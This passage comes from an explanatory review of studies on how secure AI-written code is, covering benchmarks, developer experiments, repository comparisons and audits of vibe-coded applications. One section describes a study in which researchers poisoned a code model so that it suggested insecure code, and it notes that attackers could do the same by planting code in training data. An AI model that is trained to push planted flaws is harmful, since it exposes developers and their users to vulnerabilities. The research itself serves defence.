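DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 had similar shares of programs that were both secure and correct, but for different reasons. DeepSeek wrote far more broken programs, but its working programs were about as secure as GLM 5.3's. Kimi's programs nearly always worked but were more often insecure. As a share of all programs, including broken ones, DeepSeek had the fewest insecure programs of the six models only because so many of its programs didn't work.

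The distortion is larger in SusVibes, where correctness varies more. With SWE-agent, 79% of Claude Sonnet 4's working solutions and about 65% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were insecure. As a share of all tasks, insecure working solutions made up 45% for Claude and 12% for Gemini. Gemini looks almost four times as safe by that measure, largely because it solved only 18% of the tasks.

For someone deciding whether to trust a finished application, "insecure among correct" is the more useful figure. People repair or give up on programs that don't work, so the software that reaches users comes mostly from the working ones. But each model's figure covers only the tasks that model solved, and a weak model may solve only the easy ones. Both teams therefore also compared models on tasks that all of them had solved. On the 271 such tasks in LSCBench, each agent's result stayed within a percentage point of the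 one in the table. In SusVibes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was still more secure than Claude Sonnet 4's.

### Whether whole-program tests show progress

Veracode's scanner-based test found almost no improvement between July 2025 and July 2026, while the best result on BaxBench roughly doubled in 2025, from about 30% of programs being both secure and correct to 60%. Security seems to have improved by less than this doubling suggests, because some of the increase came from better programming. The share of programs that were correct rose from 60% to 81%, a factor of 1.35, and the share of correct programs that withstood the attacks rose from about 50% to 74%, a factor of about 1.5. Together, these two factors account for the doubling. Even the factor of 1.5 may be too high, because the later measurement left out attacks that exhaust a server's memory or processor, which von Arx and colleagues had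 found unreliable.

SusVibes gives a less encouraging comparison. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all the models solved, the share of solutions that were secure fell from 30.4% to 21.4%, averaged over three agent programs. One pair of models from one company is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that a newer model can be much better at writing working code without writing safer code. LSCBench tested only current models, so it can't show whether there is a trend.

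The results are compatible because the tests cover different flaws. A model could get better at stopping most of the BaxBench attacks and still fail on cross-site scripting and log injection, the two flaws that lower Veracode's average. Results can also differ widely for the same type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection in 83% of Veracode's tasks in July 2026, but in LSCBench only 24% of the working programs were safe from it. LSCBench has only eight SQL injection vulnerabilities, all missed by the developers of real software, and is weighted towards complicated cases in large projects. These vulnerabilities are presumably much harder to spot than a missing line in a short function.

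That selection also limits what we can infer about ordinary software from the high rates. Every task in SusVibes, SecureVibeBench and LSCBench comes from a place where earlier developers wrote vulnerable code, so the original code would score zero on security. An agent that avoids the flaw a quarter of the time has done better than those developers. But the benchmarks leave out all the places where people wrote safe code and an agent might not.

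## Experiments with developers who use an AI assistant

The tests described so far scored a model's code without a developer involved. A developer using an assistant can reject or fix bad suggestions, but can also break good ones or add new flaws. To measure the combined effect, researchers give programming tasks to people with an AI assistant and to a control group without one, then look for vulnerabilities in both groups' code. These experiments are small because each participant has to spend hours on them and the researchers mostly check the code by hand. But they show how often people make the same mistakes without an assistant, which tests of a model alone can't.

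### Students with early assistants

The best-known of these experiments is also the least favourable to AI. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for six short tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The researchers later dropped one task because its wording was too vague. For each of the other five, the table gives the share of each group whose answer contained no security mistake.

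| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript, SQL) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the folder task, one participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then asked for the function to refuse any file outside `/safedir`. The assistant added a check that the path begins with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. But a path such as `/safedir/../grades.txt` passes this check and leads to a file outside the folder. The participants who got this right either knew that a program should work out where a path leads before checking it, or found that advice online. Participants with an assistant may have searched less.

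In Perry and colleagues' combined analysis, the effect of having the assistant falls just short of the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, although they call the assisted group's code "significantly less secure". The analysis adjusts for programming experience and security classes, and gives a p-value of 0.056. If the assistant made no difference, chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 6% of the time.

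In the paper's text, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, a significant difference. But the results table gives 21% for the control group, which is three people instead of one. With three, the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3). The assisted group still did worse on four of the five tasks, so the direction of the difference is believable, though its reported size is not.

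Two other experiments from the same period found little difference. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half saw suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three researchers then read all the code together and recorded the flaws in each function.

"Lost at C" is often quoted for its finding that AI users produced critical bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the control group. The 10% is the largest increase the researchers decided beforehand to tolerate, not a rise they measured. They took this method from drug trials, where a new treatment must not have much worse side effects than the old one. The measured differences between the groups were small. The assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line of code, by up to 22%. The test ruled out an increase of more than 10% for functions that compiled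 (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). Per function, the assisted group had slightly more severe flaws, with an average of 2.21 in each compiling function compared with 2.09 for the control group.

The editor logged every suggestion, so Sandoval and colleagues could trace the source of the assisted group's 564 flaws. The students wrote 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws. The suggestions were therefore about as flawed as the students' own work, which would explain why having the assistant made so little difference. One student made a memory error unprompted, rejected all five suggestions that repeated it, and still submitted code containing it twice. Another accepted suggestions containing the same error ten times and submitted code with five copies of it.

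In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, nearly all students, solve two problems in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. They checked each solution against a list of possible flaws and scored it by the percentage it avoided. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 82% both with and without Copilot. On the harder problem, a program to process a file of transactions, the median was 54% with Copilot and 42% without.

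Other researchers often cite Asare and colleagues' experiment as evidence that Copilot improves security on hard problems. But the difference in that experiment has a p-value of 0.36, so chance alone would produce one at least as large more than a third of the time. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight wrote the more secure solution with Copilot and nine without. Asare and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard problem settle for any solution that works, while Copilot's suggestions are no less secure than usual. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment is too small to support it.

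### Working developers in 2026

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. The researchers hired developers through the freelancing site Upwork to build a small Python web application where users register, log in and keep a list of links. The final sample had three groups of 53 people: one used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. In the instructions, the researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security.

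Each working program could earn up to five points, one for each flaw it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, although the difference between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065).

| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
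| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Almost nobody, with or without AI, prevented cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send a request, such as an order to delete her links, to another site where she is logged in. Gemini seems to have helped most with passwords. Nineteen of the 47 working programs written without AI stored them insecurely, compared with 17 of the 91 written with AI, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap (p ≈ 0.006).

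In Veracode's tests, models working without a developer also avoided SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting, and so did the developers here who had no AI assistant.

Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. About five more years of experience was associated with 23% or 43% higher odds of avoiding a flaw, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. Security experience didn't help, and among developers using paid Gemini, those without it scored higher (2.68) than those with some (2.00). Jost and colleagues suggest that those without security experience may have relied more on Gemini or asked it more pointed questions. The difference may also be due to chance, since the two subgroups had 19 and 31 people.

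In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers harder security work. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different one without it. The researchers varied the order and told all the developers that their code would be judged on both correctness and security.

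The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 developers managed it, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to write a desktop program that gets a user's permission to count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox. The task uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without being given the password. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in an average of 62 minutes.

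None of the solutions in either condition was fully secure. On the connection task, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it allowed an outdated, breakable version of the encryption protocol. All 44 omitted the check that the server's certificate, its digital proof of identity, carries the name of the intended server. An attacker on the same network could then pose as that server with a certificate for another site. On the OAuth task, every program the researchers checked lacked the same three protections.

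Nobody reached the pass mark, so the pass rate can't show whether Copilot helped. The counts of individual flaws can, and they barely differ with and without Copilot. But Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs from 10 to 20, and all of them were insecure. An assistant can therefore increase the amount of vulnerable software in use without raising the vulnerability rate, because more people finish their programs.

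### Why the findings differ

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, attribute much of the disagreement in this field to inconsistent methods and contexts. The experiments used different tasks, for example, and an assistant can measurably reduce security only on tasks that people would otherwise have done reasonably well. Half of Perry and colleagues' control group wrote a secure database function, so a model that often built queries by joining text together could lower that rate. Hardly any of Jost and colleagues' developers prevented cross-site request forgery unaided, so Gemini could not have lowered that rate much. Perry and colleagues found harm on every task except the one in C, and the two experiments that found little effect at the time used only C.

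Most of the experiments were also too small to detect a moderate effect. In a control group of 14, one person changes the group's result by seven percentage points. To reliably detect a fall from 50% secure answers to 40%, an experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group, and Jost and colleagues had 53. "No significant difference" in these papers means that the researchers could not tell whether there was a difference, unless they tested for a maximum difference as Sandoval and colleagues did.

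The results also depend on how each study scored security. Asare and colleagues checked solutions to the harder problem for 12 possible flaws, so a solution with one flaw scored 92%. The same solution would fail the test used by Mousavi and colleagues, who accepted only code with no flaws and found no secure solutions by that standard. Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line, which gives longer code a better score for the same number of flaws.

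Egli and Balebako recommend checking the security only of code that passes functional tests, so that broken code doesn't confuse the results. But this can remove more people from one group than from the other. On the OAuth task, it would have removed 12 of the 22 developers without Copilot and only two of those with it. The ten who finished unaided were probably stronger developers than average, so comparing them with nearly everyone in the Copilot condition would make unaided work look better than it is. Mousavi and colleagues reduced this problem by also checking programs that needed only minor repairs.

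Jost and colleagues excluded more broken programs written with free Gemini (12) than without AI (six) or with paid Gemini (three). Perry and colleagues instead kept everyone in their percentages. On the message-signing task, 36% of the assisted group's answers were unusable or impossible to judge, compared with 14% of the control group's. Some of the assisted group's very low score on that task therefore reflects failure to produce a usable answer.

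The studies also differed in their participants, who ranged from undergraduates to freelancers with decades of experience, and in how closely they monitored them. Mousavi and colleagues recorded participants' screens and excluded five people who broke the rules. Jost and colleagues ran their study remotely and relied on participants' own reports. They excluded 30 people who admitted using the wrong tools, including seven in the group that was supposed to use no AI, but others may have done the same without admitting it.

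Most of the experiments drew participants' attention to security, which probably makes the results too favourable for all participants. Asare, Mousavi, Jost and their colleagues all told participants that security mattered, and Perry and colleagues described the tasks as security-related. Developers at work seldom get such a reminder when they are asked for a new feature.

### Whether people notice insecure code

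Perry and colleagues also asked participants how secure they thought their answers were. On all five tasks, the average rating was higher in the group with the assistant, even though that group usually did worse. Participants who wrote insecure encryption code rated its security at 3.5 on average if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they didn't, though only two people in the control group wrote insecure code. Participants with insecure answers also tended to trust the assistant more. On the folder task, they rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

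Developers overrate the security of their code even without AI, though an assistant may make them somewhat more overconfident. All the solutions that Mousavi and colleagues checked were insecure, but the developers disagreed that they had solved the task securely for only three of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and eight of the 44 written without it. The difference isn't statistically significant.

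People edit what an assistant gives them, but not very much. Asare and colleagues' participants accepted about 84% of Copilot's suggestions and changed about a fifth of those they accepted. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, 87% of the secure answers differed considerably from anything the assistant had written. Editing may have made these answers secure, or people who knew enough to write secure code may have been more likely to edit.

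Developers can also ask the assistant to look for flaws, but they rarely do. Only two of Mousavi and colleagues' 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot, while five more pasted in a phrase about security from the task description. One of the two asked Copilot to review OAuth code for security, received advice about storing credentials safely, and did not act on it. The other told Copilot to behave as a security expert. Its first answer contained all three flaws that the researchers found on the connection task, including code that accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected the certificate flaw when asked to double-check.

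This exchange led the researchers to try a similar request after the experiment. They reopened the 38 chats that Copilot had saved and added the message "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". On the connection task, Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 outdated-protocol flaws and 42% of the missing server-name checks. It fixed little on the OAuth task, where it warned against leaving secrets in files but never mentioned the three missing protections. The extra sentence can evidently remove some common flaws, but no developer took part in this step, so it did not test whether people would make the request or use the answer.

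*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a harsher test of reviewing. The researchers trained a model on bad examples so that it would suggest insecure code for the experiment's tasks. An attacker might do the same by planting such code in public projects that AI companies use for training. Thirty professional developers, with an average of ten years of programming experience, then did three tasks in Python. Ten used a tool that writes code from a description, ten used one that completes code as they type, and ten had no AI.

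| Share of solutions with the flaw | Writes from a description | Completes as they type | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Commands open to tampering | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Among developers using the tool that writes code from a description, almost every flaw was the one the researchers had planted. Two of the four security specialists in that group accepted the planted code on every task. Developers with the completion tool did somewhat better, apparently because most began by searching the web for code and needed its suggestions less. But one of them, who had chosen a safe form of encryption, accepted a weaker form that the tool suggested while he was fixing an unrelated error.

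The experiment shows a worst case, since ordinary assistants aren't wrong this consistently. The participants also had only $12 and no real users at stake. Still, the experiment shows that experienced developers can overlook well-known flaws when a tool offers them working code. Nine out of ten developers without AI also made the SQL mistake, which is a reason not to attribute all such flaws to the assistant.

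### Coding agents and people who cannot program

All these comparisons used tools that complete code or answer in a chat, and several of the models are years old. A developer using such a tool sees the code in pieces and decides where each piece goes, whereas a coding agent may change a dozen files before the developer looks at any of them. No research paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a controlled experiment comparing the security of developers' work with and without an agent.

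The closest study is *From Preventive to Reactive*, an observational study by Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The developers chose between adding a feature, starting a project and fixing a bug. None of the task descriptions mentioned security.

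None of the 14 participants asked for security in their first prompt, although they had just spent part of the session talking about it. Only two found a problem that wasn't mentioned in the task. One was building a page where users edit their profiles, and noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending a different user number. This flaw is called broken access control. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included one he had not thought of.

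The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. Years of experience didn't predict who would notice the flaws. The study had no control group, so it can't show that the same people would have been more careful writing the code themselves. The setting may also have made them careless. One developer said he was satisfied with the result for the research but wouldn't have been in his job.

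There also seems to be no controlled experiment with people who can't program. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that they can put an application online without understanding how it works. Reading the code won't help them find its flaws. They could ask the AI for a security review, but it is unknown how many do so or whether they can tell a good fix from a bad one.

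The experiments with developers are also a poor guide to people who can't program because they compare code written with AI to code that similar people would have written without it. Without AI, a shop owner who can't program would have bought a product, hired someone or gone without. For her customers, the relevant comparison is between her application and whichever of those it replaced.

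## AI-written and human-written code compared

Experiments with a few dozen developers can easily miss a moderate difference between code written with and without AI. Public code offers far larger samples. Some developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their projects, label AI-written code with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", and researchers search for these comments to find it.

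For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), Schreiber and Tippe collected in February 2024 7,703 files credited to AI tools, most of them to ChatGPT. They dropped 586 files in which the words they had searched for appeared outside a comment and checked the rest with CodeQL. The tool found at least one type of flaw from MITRE's catalogue in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1%. Among files credited to ChatGPT, the vulnerability rate was 16% for Python, 9% for JavaScript and 2.5% for TypeScript.

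The paper also reports one flaw per 1,739 lines in Copilot's Python code and one per 399 in ChatGPT's, and suggests that Copilot may be the better choice for Python. Its totals don't support this. Copilot's 238 flaws in 38,697 lines come to one per 163 lines, and ChatGPT's 2,468 flaws in 565,991 lines come to one per 229.

Schreiber and Tippe scanned no human-written files, so the 12.1% figure doesn't establish whether AI writes worse code than people do. Python's higher rate might come from the models, from CodeQL's rules for Python, or from the kinds of program people write in it. People may also have written some of the flawed code, since the first flaw in a file was typically 43 lines below the comment.

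### Earlier human code from the same projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included human-written code for comparison in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments up to the end of 2025 that credited any of 11 AI tools, and matched each comment to the function or file it described. They checked samples by hand and found that 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files had been correctly identified as AI-written.

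For each piece of AI code, the researchers looked for up to two pieces of human code in the same project and language, as close as possible in location and length. The human code had to be written before the project's first labelled AI code but after the project had matured. They found matches for 36,855 functions and similar units and for 7,471 whole files.

CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.51 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. The human code also contained more passwords and access keys written directly into the program, where anyone with the code can read them.

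Most of the overall difference has little to do with security. The two most common types of alert concern unused code, such as a variable that the program sets but never reads. They made up 51.0% of the alerts for human code and 44.6% of those for AI code. Without them, the alert densities would be about 6.6 for human code and 5.6 for AI code, so unused code accounts for roughly 70% of the gap. High-risk alerts matter more for security, and they show no advantage for either human or AI code.

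High-risk alerts were more frequent in AI-written code than in human-written code for C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and less frequent for C++, Java and Python.

Mao and colleagues didn't match the AI and human code by what it does. A developer might ask ChatGPT for a function that formats dates and write the login page herself, which would make the AI code look safer because its task was less risky. There is slight evidence that developers were cautious with AI code, since about 62% of the commits (saved sets of changes) containing it came within 30 days before a release, compared with 69% of the human ones.

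### The same function written by a person and by a model

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared human-written and AI-written code for the same tasks. They collected 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 GitHub projects. Three models each wrote their own version of every function from its programmer's short description and its opening line, which gives the function's name and inputs. The researchers then checked all four versions with the security rules of the scanner Semgrep.

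The three models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model, which was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C. The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding, calculated from the published counts.

| Functions with a finding | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
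| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Every model did worse than the human programmers in Python and Java, though Qwen was only barely worse in Python. The types of flaw differed too. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Python code had about 13,400 findings of command injection, a flaw that can let an outsider's text run as a command. The human versions had 2,200. About half of the human findings in Python were failures to check for unusual conditions, which Semgrep mostly rates at its lowest severity. In Java, 62% of DeepSeek's findings were either sensitive information written to log files or debugging code left in the program.

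In C, the human functions had 13,565 high-severity findings, more than any model's. DeepSeek's had 11,491, Qwen's 6,580 and gpt-oss's 5,941. The difference was mostly in buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. The models' code had more race conditions. In a typical race condition, an attacker swaps a file after the program checks it but before the program opens it.

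### Flaws per function and flaws per line

The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, so which code looks safer can depend on whether flaws are counted per function or per line. For example, a person and a model might each write 100 functions for the same jobs. If the person's functions are 20 lines long and contain 12 flaws in total, while the model's are 10 lines long and contain nine, the model's code has fewer flaws per function (0.09 compared with 0.12) but more per thousand lines (nine compared with six).

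The results were similar in C, where gpt-oss's code had 48,222 findings of all severities and the human programmers' code had 58,061. Dividing each author's findings by the approximate size of their code (the number of functions times their average length) gives an approximate density.

| Findings per thousand lines | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 7.1 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 16.6 |
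| Java | 3.7 | 15.0 | 45.4 | 14.0 |
| C | 7.8 | 11.8 | 25.2 | 10.5 |

This resolves much of an apparent contradiction in the results on C code. Mao and colleagues found more alerts per thousand lines in AI-written C than in human-written C, including more high-risk alerts. All three models tested by Improta and colleagues also had more findings per thousand lines than the human programmers. For high-severity findings, gpt-oss was still below the human density (1.5 compared with 1.8), Qwen was about level at 1.9, and DeepSeek was at 5.8, about three times the human density.

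The models' advantage on severe flaws in C comes largely from writing less code. That could be a benefit if the shorter functions did the same job, but Improta and colleagues suspect that they often didn't, and that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. Nobody tested whether the functions worked. A function can avoid a buffer overflow simply by failing to copy the data it was supposed to copy. About 16% of Qwen's C functions were also empty or malformed, so the scanner could find little or nothing in them.

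However, code length can't explain the disagreement about Python and Java. In those languages, the models' code looks even worse per line than per function, while Mao and colleagues found lower densities of both alerts and high-risk alerts in AI-written code.

### Code that developers kept

The most likely explanation is that Mao and colleagues studied code that developers had chosen to keep. Someone who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT can ask again, edit it or discard it before adding any code to the project. Improta and colleagues scanned each model's first answer, which it wrote without access to the rest of the project. They compared these unrevised answers with published human-written functions, which developers may have corrected many times.

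*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, ran Semgrep on projects before and after each commit and counted the new findings. Vibe-coded commits had 0.47 new findings per thousand lines, almost four times the 0.12 in commits written by people alone. Commits where the person and the agent collaborated had 0.15. People may vibe-code different projects from the ones they write carefully, so the lack of review may not fully explain the difference.

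A second explanation is that labelled AI code may not represent AI code in general. Developers who write "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may be more conscientious than those who paste it in without saying so. But Schreiber and Tippe suspect that such comments are more common in teaching projects and among beginners, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Mao and colleagues' human sample may also include unlabelled AI code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

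The scanners also differed. More than 40% of the CodeQL alerts in Mao and colleagues' study were about unused code, whereas Improta and colleagues used only Semgrep's security rules. But this difference can't explain the high-risk alerts, where Mao and colleagues still found AI ahead in Python and Java.

Studies of coding agents also find that the agent code that is kept compares fairly well with human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. A flaw that lets outside text run as code appeared in 0.2% of the agents' pull requests and 0.8% of the human ones. For passwords and keys written into the code, the rate was 3.3% for Claude Code, 2.2% for human developers and 0.5% for both Codex and Cursor. A single average for AI would hide these differences between agents.

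For bugs in general, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain changes that later needed fixing. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that the last change to a file before a bug fix was an AI commit less often than chance would predict. These findings are weak evidence about security, because a bug that crashes the program gets reported and fixed, while a missing permission check can go unnoticed for years.

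### A newer model on difficult tasks

The main experiment by Improta and colleagues used models that are old or small by 2026 standards, so they also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. They gave it 600 tasks, 200 per language, from a set on which at least two of the earlier models had produced several defects or security findings of the same kind.

| Tasks with a security finding | Human | Claude Opus 4.8 |
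|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Only the Python difference was clearly statistically significant. The C difference was borderline, and the Java difference could easily be due to chance. High-severity findings were also more common in Claude's Python (7.5% of tasks, compared with 1.5% for the human programmers), but about equally common in C and Java. Claude's Python had 26 command injection findings, compared with eight in the human programmers' Python.

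Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. Claude mostly doesn't write functions as short as the older models did, so length can't explain its extra findings in Python.

The researchers chose the tasks for being error-prone, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary code. The choice may also be unfair to Claude, because other language models had failed on these tasks. If models tend to make the same mistakes, the set contains too many of Claude's weak spots and too few of the human programmers'. A set of tasks on which several people had written flawed code might have favoured Claude. The test does show that a much stronger model can still repeat the older models' mistakes when it gets one attempt and no reminder about security.

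### Running the programs instead of scanning them

All of these comparisons depend on scanners, and Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Safety* how much the results can depend on the choice of check. They used several checks to compare 7,223 C++ programs by three freely downloadable models with 1,695 human solutions to the same programming-contest problems.

| Share of programs flagged | AI | Human |
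|---|---|---|
| Scanner cppcheck | 34–46% | 45% |
| Scanner clang-tidy | 28–34% | 59% |
| Mathematical search for a failing input | 57% | 60% |
| Memory and arithmetic errors while running | 9.3% | 2.6% |

The ranges cover the three models. The third row includes only programs for which the search gave a conclusive result, and many of the inputs it found break the contest's rules. The last row comes from tools that detect errors while a program runs, such as reading outside its memory. This is the most reliable of the four checks because the errors actually occurred. It is also the only check on which the AI programs did clearly worse.

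But only 19% of the AI programs tested passed all their functional tests, compared with 75% of the human ones. Among the programs that passed, the result reversed, with 14 of 764 AI programs (1.8%) containing memory or arithmetic errors, compared with 27 of 748 human ones (3.6%).

Mahmud and colleagues put more weight on a statistical model that adjusts for the share of tests each program passed. It estimates that AI authorship roughly doubles the odds of an error. The programs that passed are probably the better guide for people who use software, since developers rarely publish programs that fail their tests. Still, the AI programs that passed may have come mainly from the easier problems, which would make the language models look better than they are.

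### Replaying known human mistakes

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested whether Copilot would repeat recorded vulnerabilities that developers had introduced in C and C++ projects. They gave Copilot the code leading up to each flaw and let it continue. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code in about 33% of cases, produced the later, fixed version in about 25%, and wrote something else in the remaining cases, roughly 42%.

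Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities. That is true on these examples, but the developers could not have done better than Copilot, because every example was one where a developer had introduced a vulnerability. Like LSCBench, the experiment left out cases where people wrote safe code and the AI might not have. Code counted as "something else" could also contain a different vulnerability.

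Copilot was also more likely to write vulnerable code when the original flaw was old, possibly because old flaws had more time to spread into the public code it was trained on.

### Company data on AI-assisted teams

Companies that sell code-checking tools have published more alarming comparisons. Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers several thousand developers at some of the largest American companies. It reports that developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits as their colleagues, and that AI-assisted teams produced ten times as many security findings.

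The tenfold increase is in total findings, not findings per line. Ten times the findings in four times the commits is 2.5 times as many per commit, and the increase per line would be the same if the commits were of similar size. But Apiiro doesn't say how many lines either group wrote, so the increase per line could be larger or smaller.

The post also uses the tenfold figure to describe growth over time, with new findings from AI-generated code rising tenfold between December 2024 and June 2025, to more than 10,000 a month. If the amount of AI-generated code also grew tenfold in those six months, its vulnerability rate did not rise.

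Some of the more specific figures have the same problem. Apiiro reports that design flaws rose by 153%, to about 2.5 times the earlier figure. If this is a count, it grew less than the number of commits did, so there were fewer design flaws per commit. The findings also include insecure cloud settings and flaws in open-source components, which are separate from mistakes in the AI-written code.

A company that produces four times as much code with the same density of flaws still has four times as many flaws to find and fix, probably with the same security team. Apiiro sells a product for this problem and recommends it at the end of its post.

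CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 pull requests written with AI and 150 apparently written without it. The AI-assisted ones averaged 10.83 issues, and the others averaged 6.45. These issues include confusing names and untidy formatting, and the largest increase was in readability problems. Security issues were "up to 2.74×" as common in the AI-assisted pull requests, which suggests that 2.74 is the highest figure for any one type of security issue and that the average was lower.

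CodeRabbit couldn't confirm which pull requests were written with AI. It looked for signs of AI and treated pull requests without them as human-written, so some AI code probably ended up in the human group and narrowed the gap. Counting issues per pull request may have widened it. If the AI-assisted pull requests were 1.7 times as long, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, so it too benefits from the conclusion that AI code needs more reviewing.

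Neither company's data can outweigh the two large academic comparisons, which report how they matched the code and which denominator they used to calculate vulnerability rates. At most, the company data suggest that AI-assisted teams have more security problems in total, which fits the experiment in which Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure programs.

### The missing baseline for whole applications

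People use whole applications rather than individual functions, but no published study seems to have audited AI-built and human-built applications by the same method. For example, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* gathered 9,041 vibe-coded applications but no matching set written by people. The audit that found at least one vulnerability in 91% of AI-built applications therefore can't show how much of that rate is due to AI.

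Human-built applications might not score much better. Scans by Improta and colleagues flagged 5.6% of human-written Python functions and 8.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. If findings were independent, an application with 20 such functions would have at least one flagged function 68% of the time if people wrote it and 81% if the model did. With 100 functions, both figures would be above 99%. Flaws cluster in real applications, so these figures aren't estimates for them, but they show that a very high rate per application is compatible with a modest difference between AI and human code, or with none.

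OWASP's 3.73% rate for broken access control can't serve as a baseline for AI-built applications, since automated tests often miss this flaw. An auditor who logs in to an AI-built application and tries to open other customers' records will find the flaw far more often. The difference between the two results would mostly reflect the difference between the tests.

In a fair comparison, auditors would review applications of similar size and purpose, some built by AI and some by people, without knowing which were which. The result would depend as much on which human-built applications were chosen as on the audit. A shop owner's vibe-coded ordering page could well be safer than one built by a cheap freelancer and less safe than one from a large e-commerce company with its own security team.

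## Security audits of AI-built applications in public use

An audit of live AI-built applications can show how many have flaws that outsiders could exploit, even without human-built applications for comparison. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Junquan Deng, Zhiyu Fan and Ruijie Meng, 2026), the most detailed such audit, examined 200 publicly accessible web applications and found at least one vulnerability in 182 of them (91%).

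### Finding applications that AI built

Owners rarely label an application as vibe-coded, so Deng, Fan and Meng searched GitHub for traces that two popular tools leave behind. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaves a settings folder named `.claude`. Lovable, a website where people build applications by describing them, writes its name into each page's metadata. They found 74,800 projects.

The researchers kept applications with some documentation, at least 500 lines of code and at least ten commits, which left 38,078. They identified AI-written code by the signatures that coding agents usually add to their commits. An application qualified only if AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. This left 9,041 applications, with a median length of about 8,250 lines. The median time from first commit to last was just over eight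 days.

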